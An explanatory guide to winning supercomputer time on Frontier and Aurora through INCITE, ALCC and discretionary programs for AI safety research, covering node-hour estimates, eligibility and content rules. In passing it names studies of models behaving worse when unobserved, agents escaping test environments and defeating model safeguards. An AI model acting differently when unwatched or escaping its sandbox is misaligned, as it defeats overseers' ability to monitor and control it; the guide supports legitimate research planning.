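# INCITE, ALCC and director's discretionary allocations for exploratory AI safety research

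## How DOE shares out time on Frontier and Aurora

The US Department of Energy (DOE) runs the supercomputers Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Both are for open science, which is roughly research meant for publication. Researchers from universities, companies and government laboratories can use them for free if they win time through one of three programs. The largest is INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), followed by the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), named after DOE's office of Advanced Scientific Computing Research. The smallest is the director's discretionary program, which each laboratory's computing center runs for itself. Past winners have mostly worked on subjects such as supernovae, proteins, turbulence and batteries, but all three programs are open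 to AI projects. AI safety research needs similar hardware, so the programs are worth considering for a safety team without a large computing budget.

### The machines and the unit of time

A supercomputer of this kind consists of thousands of separate computers, called nodes, on a network fast enough for one program to run across many of them at once. The U.S. *Department of Energy High-End Computing Revitalization Act of 2004* defined a "leadership" system as one "among the most advanced in the world" at solving scientific and engineering problems. Both machines still qualify. In November 2026, Frontier ranked third and Aurora fourth on the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's most powerful computers (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026).

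Frontier reached 1.353 exaflops (quintillion calculations per second) on the benchmark behind that ranking, according to the *2024 OLCF Operational Assessment Report* from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs the machine. It reached 11.39 exaflops on a variant that permits the less precise arithmetic common in AI work.

Each Frontier node has one AMD processor and four AMD MI250X accelerators. An accelerator, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations in parallel, and training or running an AI model consists mostly of such calculations. The system software treats each half of an MI250X as a separate GPU, so a user sees eight GPUs per node with 64 GB of memory each, or 512 GB in all, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Frontier User Guide*. The processor has a separate 512 GB of ordinary memory. Aurora's nodes are somewhat bigger, with two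 Intel processors and six Intel GPUs each, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Aurora Machine Overview*. The six GPUs have 768 GB of memory between them, according to an earlier presentation by the facility (2024).

GPU memory limits how large a model a team can load. A model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, commonly take up two bytes each, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB. That requires at least three of the eight GPUs on a Frontier node or two of the six on an Aurora node, before counting working memory. A model with 400 billion parameters needs 800 GB and doesn't fit on a single node of either machine unless the team compresses it. Neither machine has NVIDIA GPUs, which most AI research code targets, so a team should also expect to port some code.

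The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's guidance for new users lists 9,408 nodes for Frontier, while its user guide lists 9,856. The higher number is the better one to use. It equals 77 cabinets of 128 nodes, and the program's manager and two colleagues gave it to applicants for 2027 time (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, in *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*). The lower number can't be current, because the 1.353-exaflop run used 9,604 nodes. The facility also counted 83.6 million available node-hours in 2024, and 9,408 nodes running nonstop through that leap year would have supplied only 82.6 million. *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer*, another of the facility's descriptions, lists about 74 cabinets, so the most likely explanation is that the machine grew and some pages weren't updated. The difference is under 5% and matters mainly for rules based on a fraction of the machine,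 such as the definition of a capability job as a single job on at least 20% of the nodes. Aurora has 10,624 nodes, a figure that seems undisputed.

Both centers allocate time in node-hours. A job that runs on 100 nodes for ten hours uses 1,000 node-hours, and all of Frontier running for a day uses about 237,000. A job that keeps only one of a Frontier node's eight GPUs busy uses as many node-hours as a job of the same length that keeps all eight busy. A node-hour provides eight GPU-hours on Frontier, by the software's count, and six on Aurora. The two machines use different chips, and a project can't move hours from one to the other.

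An allocation is a grant of node-hours on a named machine for a fixed period. NERSC, a third DOE computing center, in Berkeley, California, compares using one to withdrawing from a bank account (*Allocations Overview and Eligibility*), though the account holds machine time rather than money. Berrill and colleagues value an average INCITE award at several million dollars, but none of it can pay a salary, so a safety team would have to fund its researchers from another source. Berrill and colleagues also advise applicants to consider whether they have people ready to do the work, and give a team still waiting to hire a postdoc as an example of one that doesn't. INCITE winners do get data storage and help from a staff scientist, who usually supports four or five projects (INCITE 2024).

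### How the three programs divide the time

The same 2004 law requires the Secretary of Energy to give researchers in industry, universities, national laboratories and other federal agencies access to leadership systems "on a competitive, merit-reviewed basis". It doesn't mention INCITE or ALCC, or set any percentages. The programs and percentages are DOE policy, which the department could presumably change without Congress.

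Under current policy, INCITE gets up to 60% of the time on each machine, ALCC 30% and the discretionary program 10%. The shares were different in Frontier's early days, when the Exascale Computing Project, a DOE effort to prepare for computers of this size, used part of the machine. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility describes the 2024 shares as a return to the older arrangement.

INCITE's documents give ALCC's share as a flat 30%, but the DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* for ALCC gives it as "10% to 30%", probably because ALCC also awards time at NERSC. The Office's *Accessing ASCR Facilities* lists the program's share as 30% at Oak Ridge and Argonne and 10% at NERSC. For Frontier and Aurora, 30% is therefore the better working figure, though the range in the call allows DOE to offer less.

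Actual shares are close to the policy. On Frontier in 2024, INCITE projects used 43.4 million node-hours (63% of the total), ALCC projects 18.8 million (27%) and discretionary projects 6.8 million (10%). Elsewhere, the facility's same assessment gives slightly different shares of 61.8%, 28.1% and 10.1%. More recent totals look similar. INCITE awarded 37 million node-hours on Frontier and 29.3 million on Aurora for 2026, and the ALCC call offers an estimated 20 million on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora for the year that began in July 2026.

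A safety team that applies for discretionary time competes with other uses of that 10%, so less is available than the figure suggests. Berrill and colleagues note that the 10% includes the centers' own strategic programs, and Oak Ridge also uses it for partnerships inside the laboratory. Teams preparing INCITE and ALCC proposals use it for test runs.

The table shows who controls each program and what its managers want from it. It is based on INCITE's 2027 call, the ALCC call, and the two centers' descriptions of their discretionary awards, including the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *allocation programs and awards*.

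| Program | Who runs it | Who decides | How often it opens | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | The Oak Ridge and Argonne facilities jointly | A committee of facility directors, the program manager and senior staff, using outside reviewers' rankings; DOE must approve each project | Once a year | "Transformational advances in science and technology" from projects too large for other machines |
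| ALCC | DOE's ASCR office | ASCR leaders and program managers from across DOE, after outside peer review and a technical check by the centers | Once a year | High-risk, high-payoff work close to DOE's mission; national emergencies; a wider community of leadership users |
| Director's discretionary | Each facility separately | The facility itself; at Oak Ridge, a resource council with independent referees | All year | Preparation for INCITE and ALCC; exploratory work and new topics; education; partnerships |

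A safety team has to convince different people in each program. INCITE gives the most weight to outside scientists' view of a project's potential impact, and technical readiness alone isn't enough to win time. The typical panels INCITE lists cover fields like materials science, computational biology, engineering and chemistry, although a separate data and AI panel may also read a proposal where appropriate. At ALCC, DOE's own program managers choose projects based on research quality and fit with DOE and national priorities. For discretionary time, INCITE's comparison of the three programs lists a review of "strategic impact and feasibility" in place of scientific peer review. That review should be quicker to satisfy, but the outcome depends more on the center's priorities that year.

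None of the stated purposes mentions AI safety. AI projects in general are welcome, and INCITE's managers explicitly invite machine-learning projects, but their wording leans toward AI as a tool. They encourage proposals that use data-driven discovery to make breakthroughs in science and engineering. A project that studies the AI model itself fits better under computer science, which both INCITE and ALCC include among their fields. That category looks workable for safety research, though it wasn't designed for it.

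INCITE and ALCC both use the phrase "high-risk, high-payoff", but this may be less encouraging for exploratory research than it sounds, because a project with an uncertain outcome can still have a fixed plan. A physicist can propose a simulation that will quite likely fail to show anything and still specify every run to the hour. Only the discretionary program's stated purpose includes work whose direction is not yet settled. Argonne offers "flexible allocations for exploratory work", and one of Oak Ridge's three goals for its discretionary time is to bring in "new and nontraditional research topics".

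### Safety research that can't be fully planned

An exploratory safety project is research on the behavior, inner workings or risks of AI models in which the later experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Many projects in interpretability, the study of what computations inside a trained model produce its behavior, are like this. Suppose a team wants to know why an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run) tends to agree with users who are plainly wrong. The team runs the model on a large set of conversations and saves its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to each word. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses those numbers as a long list of features, with only a few active at a time. One of the features may track something a person can name, such as how confident the user sounds. The team suppresses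 that feature and reruns the conversations. If the model stops agreeing so readily, the team looks for the same mechanism in other models. If the model agrees as readily as before, the feature probably wasn't the cause, and the team may have to train more autoencoders on other layers, or drop the method and compare copies of the model saved at different points in its training. These follow-ups need very different amounts of computing, and the team can't know which one it needs until it has run the suppression test.

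Evaluation, the testing of what models can and will do, branches in much the same way. Suppose a team asks whether models behave worse when they have reason to think nobody is watching. It writes 300 scenarios in two versions, one with signs of oversight and one without, and runs each version 50 times on six models. That makes 180,000 runs, and a short pilot would give a reasonable estimate of the computer time they need. If one model does behave worse, the team might look for the cause by retraining copies of it with different parts of the training data removed. This would take far more computer time, and the number of copies would depend on how many possible causes the team identifies from the first results. If no model behaves differently, the models may be consistent or the scenarios may have been unconvincing. The team would then go back to rewriting scenarios and might use almost no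 computer time for weeks. A budget for the second half of the year would have to cover both cases, rather than an average of the two.

INCITE and ALCC together allocate about 90% of the time on Frontier and Aurora, and both choose projects once a year based on written proposals. This is difficult for AI safety teams whose later experiments depend on earlier results, and it is unclear whether they could compete for a large award from either program or would have to depend on the discretionary 10%. Much safety research is easier to plan. A team running a fixed set of tests on a fixed list of models can specify its work about as precisely as a team running a fluid simulation, and physicists also change course midway through projects.

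## Working out how many node-hours a safety project needs

The three programs make awards of very different sizes, so a safety team needs to estimate roughly how much computing it will use before choosing between them. AI researchers usually count GPU-hours, and converting those into node-hours on Frontier or Aurora takes a few steps.

### From an experiment to node-hours

For one kind of run, the estimate is:

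nodes × hours per run × number of runs

The team then adds a margin for runs that fail or need repeating. Most projects involve several kinds of run, and Berrill and colleagues suggest that applicants list exploratory, big and analysis runs separately, with the nodes and hours for each. So a safety team can include exploratory runs openly, but it still has to say how many there will be.

The hours per run are usually the hardest part to estimate. The most reliable method is to time a representative version of the experiment on the machine the team is applying for, and INCITE recommends getting a discretionary award to do this. A team that can't may start from measurements on other machines. For Aurora, INCITE accepts data from NVIDIA's A100, a GPU that many AI researchers have used. For Frontier, it prefers at least some data from an AMD GPU, ideally the MI250X, and a team without any has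 to explain how it extrapolated. A team that has used only NVIDIA hardware will probably find its Aurora estimate easier to defend.

GPU-hours from an earlier project or a published study can give a first guess at the node-hours needed. LCRC, a separate computing center at Argonne, calculates GPU-hours as nodes × GPUs per node × hours. Dividing GPU-hours by the number of GPUs per node therefore gives node-hours, so 8,000 GPU-hours become 1,000 node-hours on Frontier. This assumes that the job keeps all eight GPUs busy and that each is as fast as the GPU in the original work, which is often wrong. INCITE's *How should PIs request time on exascale systems Frontier (OLCF) and Aurora*, a guide for principal investigators, gives a better conversion for Aurora, counting two node-hours on Polaris, an older Argonne machine with four A100s per node, as one on Aurora. An Aurora node-hour is thus worth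 about eight A100-hours, even though the node has only six GPUs. The guide was written before Aurora was available, so a measurement is better if the project can get one.

A team that plans to train models can also estimate node-hours from the amount of arithmetic. As a rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens therefore needs about 4.8 × 10²¹ calculations. Frontier's best result on the lower-precision benchmark comes to a little under 1.2 petaflops (quadrillion calculations per second) per node. Real training is slower than a benchmark. If it reaches a third of that benchmark speed, or 0.4 petaflops, the run would take about 3,300 node-hours. Using more nodes would finish the run sooner but usually increase the total somewhat, because the nodes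 spend time exchanging data.

### The smallest number of nodes

Memory often determines how many nodes a run needs, whatever its speed. A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2,000 GB. Four Frontier nodes have 2,048 GB of GPU memory between them, which would leave 48 GB. In practice, that is too little for the intermediate results of each calculation and the running record of every conversation the model is processing. An interpretability team may also want to keep copies of the activations. Eight nodes is the sensible number to plan on, because it would leave about half the memory free.

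Three Aurora nodes have 2,304 GB of GPU memory, which leaves about 300 GB free after loading the same model. Six nodes would leave more than half of their GPU memory free. ALCF's *Aurora System Updates* (2025) announced a cut in the ordinary memory available to users on each node, but GPU memory stayed the same.

Compression reduces these numbers. At one byte per parameter, the trillion-parameter model takes up 1 TB and fits comfortably on four Frontier nodes. This may be a good trade for an evaluation, but it is riskier for interpretability because compression changes the values the team wants to study. The team would have to check that its findings also hold in the original model. Training needs more memory, commonly around 16 bytes per parameter, because the GPUs must store the corrections to each parameter as well as the parameter itself. A trillion-parameter model would then need at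 least 32 Frontier nodes, before counting any working memory.

Interpretability teams should estimate storage at the same time, because saved activations quickly take up space. Suppose a model has 60 layers and produces 8,192 numbers per layer for every token. At two bytes per number, saving all of them for a billion tokens takes just under one petabyte (1,000 TB). INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* require a specific justification once a project's temporary storage exceeds one petabyte. A team can store less by saving only a few layers, or by training its autoencoders on the activations as the model produces them, but the second option uses more node-hours because the model has to run again for each new batch of autoencoders.

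### Three example projects

The first example is an interpretability team that keeps a trillion-parameter model loaded on eight Frontier nodes around the clock for 90 days. This takes 8 × 24 × 90 = 17,280 node-hours. The facilities limit how long a single job can run, so the team would have to submit a chain of shorter jobs and reload the model at the start of each. It would also waste node-hours overnight unless it queued experiments to run then.

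In the second, an evaluation team runs eight copies of the same model at once across 64 nodes, for 12 hours a day on 200 days. That comes to 64 × 12 × 200 = 153,600 node-hours.

The third team wants to know which parts of the training data cause a harmful behavior. It trains 50 models, leaving out different data each time, and each run takes 500 nodes for 24 hours. The total is 500 × 24 × 50 = 600,000 node-hours. At the speed assumed above, each run could train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 360 billion tokens.

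A 15% margin for failed and repeated runs seems reasonable for code the team has already tested on the machine, and it raises the three totals to about 19,900, 176,600 and 690,000. INCITE's instructions don't set a standard margin. A team whose test jobs fail more than 15% of the time should use its own failure rate and explain it.

All three examples have a fixed plan, but the totals are much less certain for a project that branches, such as the earlier evaluation of whether models behave worse when they seem to be unobserved. If a pilot shows that one node completes 200 runs an hour, the first stage of 180,000 runs needs 900 node-hours. If the team then finds an effect and retrains 20 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each, it needs about 67,000 more. If it finds no effect and rewrites its scenarios, it might need another 900. Because the branches differ so much,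 it makes more sense to estimate each one separately and ask first for the stage that the team can specify.

### What each program awards

The table gives the main figures for the two machines. The INCITE figures come from Berrill and colleagues and INCITE's call for 2027. The ALCC limits come from the DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap*. For discretionary awards, the typical size comes from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's guidance for new users, and the 2024 figures come from *High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025).

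| Node-hours | Frontier | Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| INCITE, expected award for 2027 | 500,000 to 2 million | 500,000 to 2 million |
| INCITE, average award for 2026 | 827,000 | 871,000 |
| INCITE, median award for 2026 | 700,000 | 780,000 |
| ALCC, largest request allowed | 2 million | 2 million |
| Discretionary, typical award | 15,000 to 20,000 | Varies with readiness to scale |
| Discretionary, average award in 2024 | About 28,800 | – |
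| Discretionary, range in 2024 | 5,000 to 500,000 or more | – |

INCITE's expected range is flexible at both ends. OLCF (2026), the Oak Ridge facility, announced an award of 470,000 node-hours on Frontier to astrophysicist Brant Robertson for work on the gas between galaxies. A team that wants more than 2 million node-hours on one machine has to be "very explicit" about why, and should talk to the program's manager or a facility's director of science. A project can also ask for time on both Frontier and Aurora. A nuclear physics project led by Gaute Hagen at Oak Ridge won 1 million node-hours on Frontier and 1.2 million on Aurora for 2026, according to INCITE (2026).

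ALCC is stricter about its maximum. The DOE Office of Science treats a request over the cap as non-responsive and doesn't review it. The cap has changed, so a team should check the figure for its own year. It was previously 25% of the available hours, which allowed 5.5 million on Frontier but only 1.38 million on Aurora.

ALCC awards, which the Office describes as "small-medium", are small only by the standards of these machines. In July 2025 the Department of Energy (2025) announced more than 38 million node-hours for 56 ALCC projects, an average of about 680,000 each. INCITE's 75 projects for 2026 averaged about 917,000 by the same method. Both averages mix node-hours from different machines, so the comparison is rough, but a typical ALCC project is clearly much closer in size to an INCITE project than to a discretionary one.

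Oak Ridge's two figures for discretionary awards look inconsistent, possibly because a few awards of several hundred thousand node-hours pull the average well above what most projects get. The "typical" figure may also be out of date, because the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility quoted the same 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours in 2021 for Summit, Frontier's predecessor, which had quite different nodes. For planning purposes, a request for up to about 30,000 node-hours on Frontier is ordinary, but one above 100,000 is unusual. At Argonne, award size depends on the application and how well it can scale, according to ALCF's *Director's Discretionary Allocation Program*.

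### Which program fits which project

The interpretability team needs 17,280 node-hours, or just under 20,000 with its margin, which fits the discretionary program. That is close to what Oak Ridge calls typical and below the 2024 average, but far too small for INCITE.

The team training 50 models could apply to INCITE or ALCC. Its 600,000 node-hours are within INCITE's expected range, a little under the median Frontier award, and less than a third of ALCC's cap. The choice would depend more on the subject and timing than on the size. It would also depend on whether the team could justify 500-node jobs, which use about 5% of Frontier and are well short of a capability job. The discretionary program is a poor prospect, since one such project would have taken almost 9% of all the discretionary time researchers used on Frontier in 2024.

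The best program for the evaluation team, which needs 153,600 node-hours, is less clear. INCITE's call says that requests below 20% of the average award on a machine may suit another program better, unless they make a strong case for needing leadership computing. For Frontier, 20% of 827,000 is about 165,000 node-hours. The team's request is slightly below that threshold, but adding its margin would put it slightly above.

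The threshold is also less exact than it looks. Berrill and colleagues list 50 projects sharing 37 million node-hours on Frontier, which would make the average award 740,000 rather than 827,000, and the threshold 148,000. They don't explain the difference. INCITE's instructions to authors also apply the 20% to the "average award noted above", but the only figure above is the range of 500,000 to 2 million. A team near the threshold should ask the program's manager, as the instructions suggest, and assume that its case for needing the machine will matter more than a difference of 10,000 node-hours.

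ALCC is probably the better choice for this team if its work fits DOE's priorities. The program has a cap but no published minimum, and the DOE Office of Science says it supports a range of project sizes. The team could also ask Oak Ridge for a discretionary award. Awards of the size it needs exist, but this one would be more than five times the 2024 average.

Projects between about 30,000 and 150,000 node-hours are larger than most discretionary awards and usually too small for INCITE, which leaves ALCC as the only large program that might readily take them. Many safety projects could fall in this range. Retraining 20 small models, as in the branching evaluation, takes 67,000 node-hours, and four of the interpretability team's 90-day campaigns would take 69,000. In 2024 Oak Ridge had a program for projects of roughly this size, SummitPLUS, which it created when it kept Summit running for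 an extra year. According to Abraham and colleagues, SummitPLUS awards ranged from 20,000 to 300,000 Summit node-hours and averaged 175,000. The program ended when Oak Ridge shut Summit down that November.

### Why padding a request is likely to fail

A team that needs 60,000 node-hours would have trouble hiding the excess if it asked for 200,000 to be taken seriously by INCITE. The proposal must include the planned runs and measurements of how fast the code runs, so a reviewer can calculate the node-hours needed. To justify the larger request, the team would have to invent another 140,000 node-hours of experiments and give each one a purpose, a date and a place in the required milestone table, which ties the project's goals to its computing.

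Two separate groups check the estimate. INCITE (2026) asks its peer reviewers whether applicants have adequately estimated their needs and justified the request, and its technical assessors whether the time and storage are "reasonably estimated" and linked to milestones. The assessors' lowest rating, "Not Ready or Not Appropriate", covers projects that could reach their goals without INCITE's resources. Requesting extra node-hours won't help a project avoid this rating if it could run on a smaller machine.

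Bundling small jobs into one large job only to reach the required scale doesn't help either, because INCITE says such bundling "will not be judged as capability computing". INCITE does accept ensembles (large sets of separate or loosely linked runs) if the total work would take unreasonably long on a smaller machine and the team has software to manage the runs. The 50 training runs might qualify, but the interpretability team's 90 days on eight nodes almost certainly wouldn't, since a university cluster or cloud provider could supply 64 GPUs for three months.

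Several safety teams could try to reach INCITE's scale by applying together, but this works only if their projects depend on each other. INCITE's call discourages "umbrella" proposals, which it defines as collections of individual projects on one problem with no clear relationship between them. Five groups studying deception in five different ways would probably fit that description, but they would have a better argument if they tested the same set of models and used each other's results.

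A team that expects INCITE to cut its request would do better to show which experiments it could still complete with half the time than to pad the request. It is reasonable to expect a cut, since applicants asked for 82 million node-hours on Frontier for 2026, more than twice what INCITE awarded. When time is short, the awards committee considers how much each project needs to achieve significant results, and Berrill and colleagues say that a clear link between runs and milestones helps it preserve as many milestones as possible. Planning for a cut is fairly natural in an exploratory project, because the early experiments usually need the fewest node-hours and the later ones depend on them.

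A larger experiment justifies a larger request if the extra runs answer a real question. For example, testing 20 models instead of six could show whether a behavior becomes more common as models grow, and reviewers can judge whether that is worth the additional time. Development work, such as porting code to AMD GPUs, can also justify more time, and INCITE asks for a separate estimate of it in its instructions.

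The instructions also make exceptions for small requests from two kinds of project. The first is algorithm development and other computer science that needs a large part of the machine briefly, and the second is any project with a clear need for some other feature of the hardware or infrastructure. For example, a team testing a way to monitor a model's activations during very large training jobs might need 2,000 nodes for two hours per test. Twenty tests would use 80,000 node-hours, about half of the guideline, and the team could apply without asking for more. Most evaluation and interpretability projects of that size would have trouble using the first exception, because they could do the same work on far fewer nodes over a longer period.

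## Who may apply and what research is excluded

The programs' eligibility rules differ most on how a project is funded and how it relates to DOE's work. Three example applicants illustrate the differences: a university group with a grant from a philanthropic foundation, a nonprofit safety institute that depends on donations, and a researcher with no employer or university post.

### INCITE

INCITE has the most open rules. Researchers from any country can apply, alone or in a team, and they don't need a DOE grant, a collaborator at a DOE laboratory or a topic that fits DOE's mission. DOE must still approve each project, and Berrill and colleagues don't say why it might refuse one.

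The strictest condition is that applicants must already have committed funding for salaries and everything else the project needs when they apply. INCITE treats anyone who can't show this as ineligible. The university group qualifies if its grant covers the award period. The nonprofit could have trouble if it raises its budget one year at a time, because it has to apply more than seven months before the award begins. It should probably get a written commitment from a donor before applying.

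INCITE also sets aside 10% of its time for an Early Career Track, open to researchers within ten years of their PhD who have never led an INCITE project. Many safety researchers would qualify. According to Berrill and colleagues, 13 of 37 early-career applicants (35%) won awards for 2026, compared with 46% of all new proposals. The lower rate isn't a reason to avoid the track, because some of the 13 might have been rejected without it.

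An unaffiliated researcher can submit a proposal but would struggle to use an award, because they have no institution to sign the required user agreement. Oak Ridge requires an agreement between the lead researcher's institution and UT-Battelle, the company that manages the laboratory. At Argonne, every team member's home institution must sign one, according to ALCF's *What you need to do*. The most practical solution is probably a visiting post at a university that already has an agreement.

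### ALCC and the question of sponsorship

Under the ALCC call, applicants don't need Department of Energy (DOE) sponsorship, but the department's *ALCC FAQ* adds three conditions. A project must already have funding from another source, it must match a DOE office or research area, and the applicant must name a program manager or project sponsor. The department also says that projects without input from "the sponsor program" won't be competitive.

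These statements are compatible because the first is about eligibility and the last is about the chance of selection. DOE doesn't have to fund a project for it to be eligible. But reviewers consider a project's priority to a DOE program as part of its merit, and DOE program managers make the final selection, so an eligible project that isn't a priority for any DOE program can still have little chance of being selected.

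The university group could list its foundation program officer as the sponsor, which seems to satisfy the form. But a foundation officer can't tell DOE whether the work matters to ASCR, so it is safer to assume that the group also needs support from someone inside DOE. It could write to an ASCR program manager before applying, or add a national laboratory co-investigator whose DOE-funded work overlaps with the project. Adding a co-investigator may be easier, since that person already has a program manager to ask.

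DOE may also reject a proposal without review if it lacks a "recognized funding source". DOE doesn't define the term. A foundation grant administered by a university should count, but personal savings or an informal promise from a donor probably wouldn't. ALCC awards can last up to three years, and the applicant needs funding for the whole award period, so a group with a one-year grant should ask for one year. The group should also have its grant number ready, because DOE's *Proposal Submission Information* lists an award number among the items on the form, although the FAQ says applicants don't need one.

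The nonprofit's eligibility is less clear. ALCC's lead researchers must belong to a "university, lab, agency or industry", and an independent institute might not count as a lab. Oak Ridge's user policies do include a category for nonprofit lead researchers, so the difficulty is ALCC's wording, not access to Frontier. The nonprofit should ask ALCC before writing a 15-page proposal, or let a university partner lead. The unaffiliated researcher is ineligible, because lacking a recognized institution is another ground for rejection without review.

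The discretionary programs have fewer conditions. ALCF accepts researchers from industry, academia and government agencies who can show a need for a leadership-class machine. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility doesn't list outside funding or a matching DOE research area among its steps for getting an award. Both centers still require the user agreements.

| Applicant | INCITE | ALCC | Discretionary |
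|---|---|---|---|
| University group with a foundation grant | Eligible | Eligible, but a weak candidate without support inside DOE | Eligible |
| Nonprofit safety institute | Eligible if its funding is committed | Unclear; safer with a university as lead | Probably eligible |
| Unaffiliated researcher | Can apply, but needs an institution to sign the user agreement | Not eligible | Needs an institution to sign the user agreement |

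### Whether safety research counts as DOE mission work

Mission fit matters most at ALCC, where the Department of Energy (DOE) may reject work unrelated to its missions without review. DOE's *2020 ALCC Review Questions* asked reviewers to judge projects against missions such as energy security, scientific discovery, the study of matter and better scientific facilities. AI wasn't on that list, but the current call names it as one of the approaches ALCC supports.

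The best argument that safety research is eligible is that it counts as computer science, which the call lists among DOE's mission applications. An applicant can choose ASCR as the matching research area. Interpretability clearly fits, since it studies a particular kind of program.

Applicants might also justify their research on national security grounds. The 2020 questions included the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, as a research area. DOE would also have an obvious interest in whether an AI model could help someone attack the power grid. However, the work closest to DOE's security mission is also the most likely to break the content rules described below.

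Federal policy also gives some support, as the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for investment in AI interpretability, control and robustness (how well a model holds up under attack or in unfamiliar conditions). ALCC's aims for 2026–27 go beyond energy to include national interests in technological innovation and economic competitiveness, according to ALCF's *Now Open 2026-2027 ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge ALCC CFP*. A safety team may get some credit for being new, because ALCC tries to widen who can use these machines.

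The case against is that DOE mostly treats AI as a tool for other science. The Action Plan proposed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead the new interpretability program, so a DOE program manager could reasonably think the subject is another agency's responsibility. DOE's own large AI effort is the Genesis Mission. Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) listed its aims as breakthroughs in energy, discovery science and national security. By October it had 297 projects, and Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) described the newest ones as meant to advance super intelligence "for science". Argonne's APEX program similarly looks for new applications of AI within a scientific field, according to ALCF.

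A safety project filed under ASCR should pass the relevance check, but it could easily lose to projects that DOE's program managers care about more. Its chances would improve if it studied a problem that DOE itself has. Genesis projects are useful only if scientists can trust their models' outputs, so DOE has a reason to care about some kinds of model failure. For example, a team studying why a model agrees with users who are plainly wrong could test whether it also agrees with a physicist who has misread an experiment, and look for the same internal mechanism in both cases. Reviewers will look for the link to DOE's problem in the planned runs, so the experiments have to change and not only the summary.

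### Evaluations of dangerous capabilities

Both machines are for unclassified research. Berrill and colleagues list information that projects can't have on them, including personally identifiable information, classified information, two categories of controlled nuclear information, and information about developing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

The last category is a serious problem for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which measure whether a model could help someone cause great harm. OLCF makes the lead researcher responsible for knowing whether a project *generates* prohibited information, so the rule covers a model's answers as well as the team's questions. If a team asks a model 1,000 questions about making a virus spread more easily, the correct answers could be prohibited information even though the questions may be harmless, and the team wouldn't know until it had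 run the test. The team couldn't rely on the model to refuse, because such evaluations often disable refusals to measure what the model can do.

Argonne's rule is slightly less strict. ALCF's *Data Policy* prohibits sensitive or national security information unless the lead researcher and the facility's leadership document and approve it. They seem unlikely to approve weapons information on a machine for open science. A full evaluation of weapons knowledge therefore belongs on a secure system elsewhere.

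A team could still do much of the preparation on Frontier or Aurora. For example, it could measure a model's general knowledge of biology with textbook questions. It could also use a harmless subject, such as the rules of cricket, to develop a method for removing knowledge from a model, and run only the final test on the secure system.

Different rules affect cybersecurity evaluations. OLCF bans users from intentionally introducing or using malicious software, getting around access controls, and reverse-engineering copyrighted software without authorization. A typical evaluation asks a model to write working attack code for a deliberately flawed program. The team could run the model on Frontier and the attack code on an isolated computer elsewhere, but a file on Frontier containing a working computer worm might break the malicious software rule even if nobody ran it. The team should describe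 the test to the facility and get a written answer before starting. Asking a model to find and explain bugs in open-source code is much less likely to break these rules.

Testing whether an AI agent tries to escape its test environment is especially problematic on a federal computer, because an agent that succeeded would have broken the computer's access controls. Such tests need an isolated machine that the team controls.

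These limits don't affect most other safety research. The 300 scenarios described earlier, which test whether models behave worse when unobserved, require no weapons information or attack code, nor does most interpretability work. An exploratory team should still recheck the rules whenever it changes direction, because harmless early work can lead to prohibited research.

### Studies of real conversations

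People tell chatbots their names, employers, illnesses and family problems, so a collection of real chats will almost certainly contain personally identifiable information. The ordinary rules don't allow such a collection on either machine. Researchers can't avoid this restriction by using ALCC time at NERSC, because that center also prohibits personal and health information.

A team can remove identifying details from the chats before uploading them. Software finds names and phone numbers fairly well, but it is worse at spotting combinations of details that identify someone, such as a job, a town and a rare disease. A study of how models respond to emotional distress might also need the details that the software removes. Invented conversations avoid the problem, but the team then has to show that they resemble real ones.

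Approved projects can also process personal and health information on Frontier through Citadel, a protected system that Oak Ridge originally built to analyze the health records of US veterans. OLCF's *Arx2 storage system gets a powerful upgrade* (2025) describes the performance as "Frontier-level", so a team wouldn't have to use a much smaller computer.

The protected system would make an AI project slower to run. According to OLCF's *Scalable Protected Infrastructure (SPI)*, users can connect only from approved internet addresses, and the system restarts the nodes before and after each job. The login and compute nodes can't reach the internet, so a team would have to transfer everything in beforehand. It couldn't download a model or a software package during a job, or send chats to a commercial model for grading.

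A project can't use both the protected and ordinary parts of Frontier. A team that wants to study real chats in one experiment and invented ones in another would need either two projects or one run entirely under the protected part's stricter rules. If real chats are only a possible later stage, the better plan is to start with an ordinary project and apply separately for a protected one when the need is clear.

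### Publication and proprietary work

In return for free computing, users at Oak Ridge agree to make their "best efforts" to publish in an open journal or conference. This could be a problem for a safety team that finds a reliable way to defeat a model's safeguards and doesn't want to release the details. Delaying publication while the developer fixes the flaw or leaving out the most dangerous details seems compatible with the agreement, but planning from the start to keep the main results secret is not.

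A project is proprietary if the team wants to own its results or keep them private. INCITE accepts proprietary projects but charges them the full cost of the computing, which most safety organizations can't afford for an average award. ALCC doesn't accept projects that need a proprietary user agreement. However, according to the Department of Energy, it lets industrial partners keep some of their work private if they release a meaningful set of results.

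INCITE says that using proprietary software or input data doesn't by itself make a project proprietary. So if an AI company gave the university group an unreleased model to study, the group could publish its findings and still compute for free. It would have to declare the model as sensitive and leave any confidential details out of the proposal.

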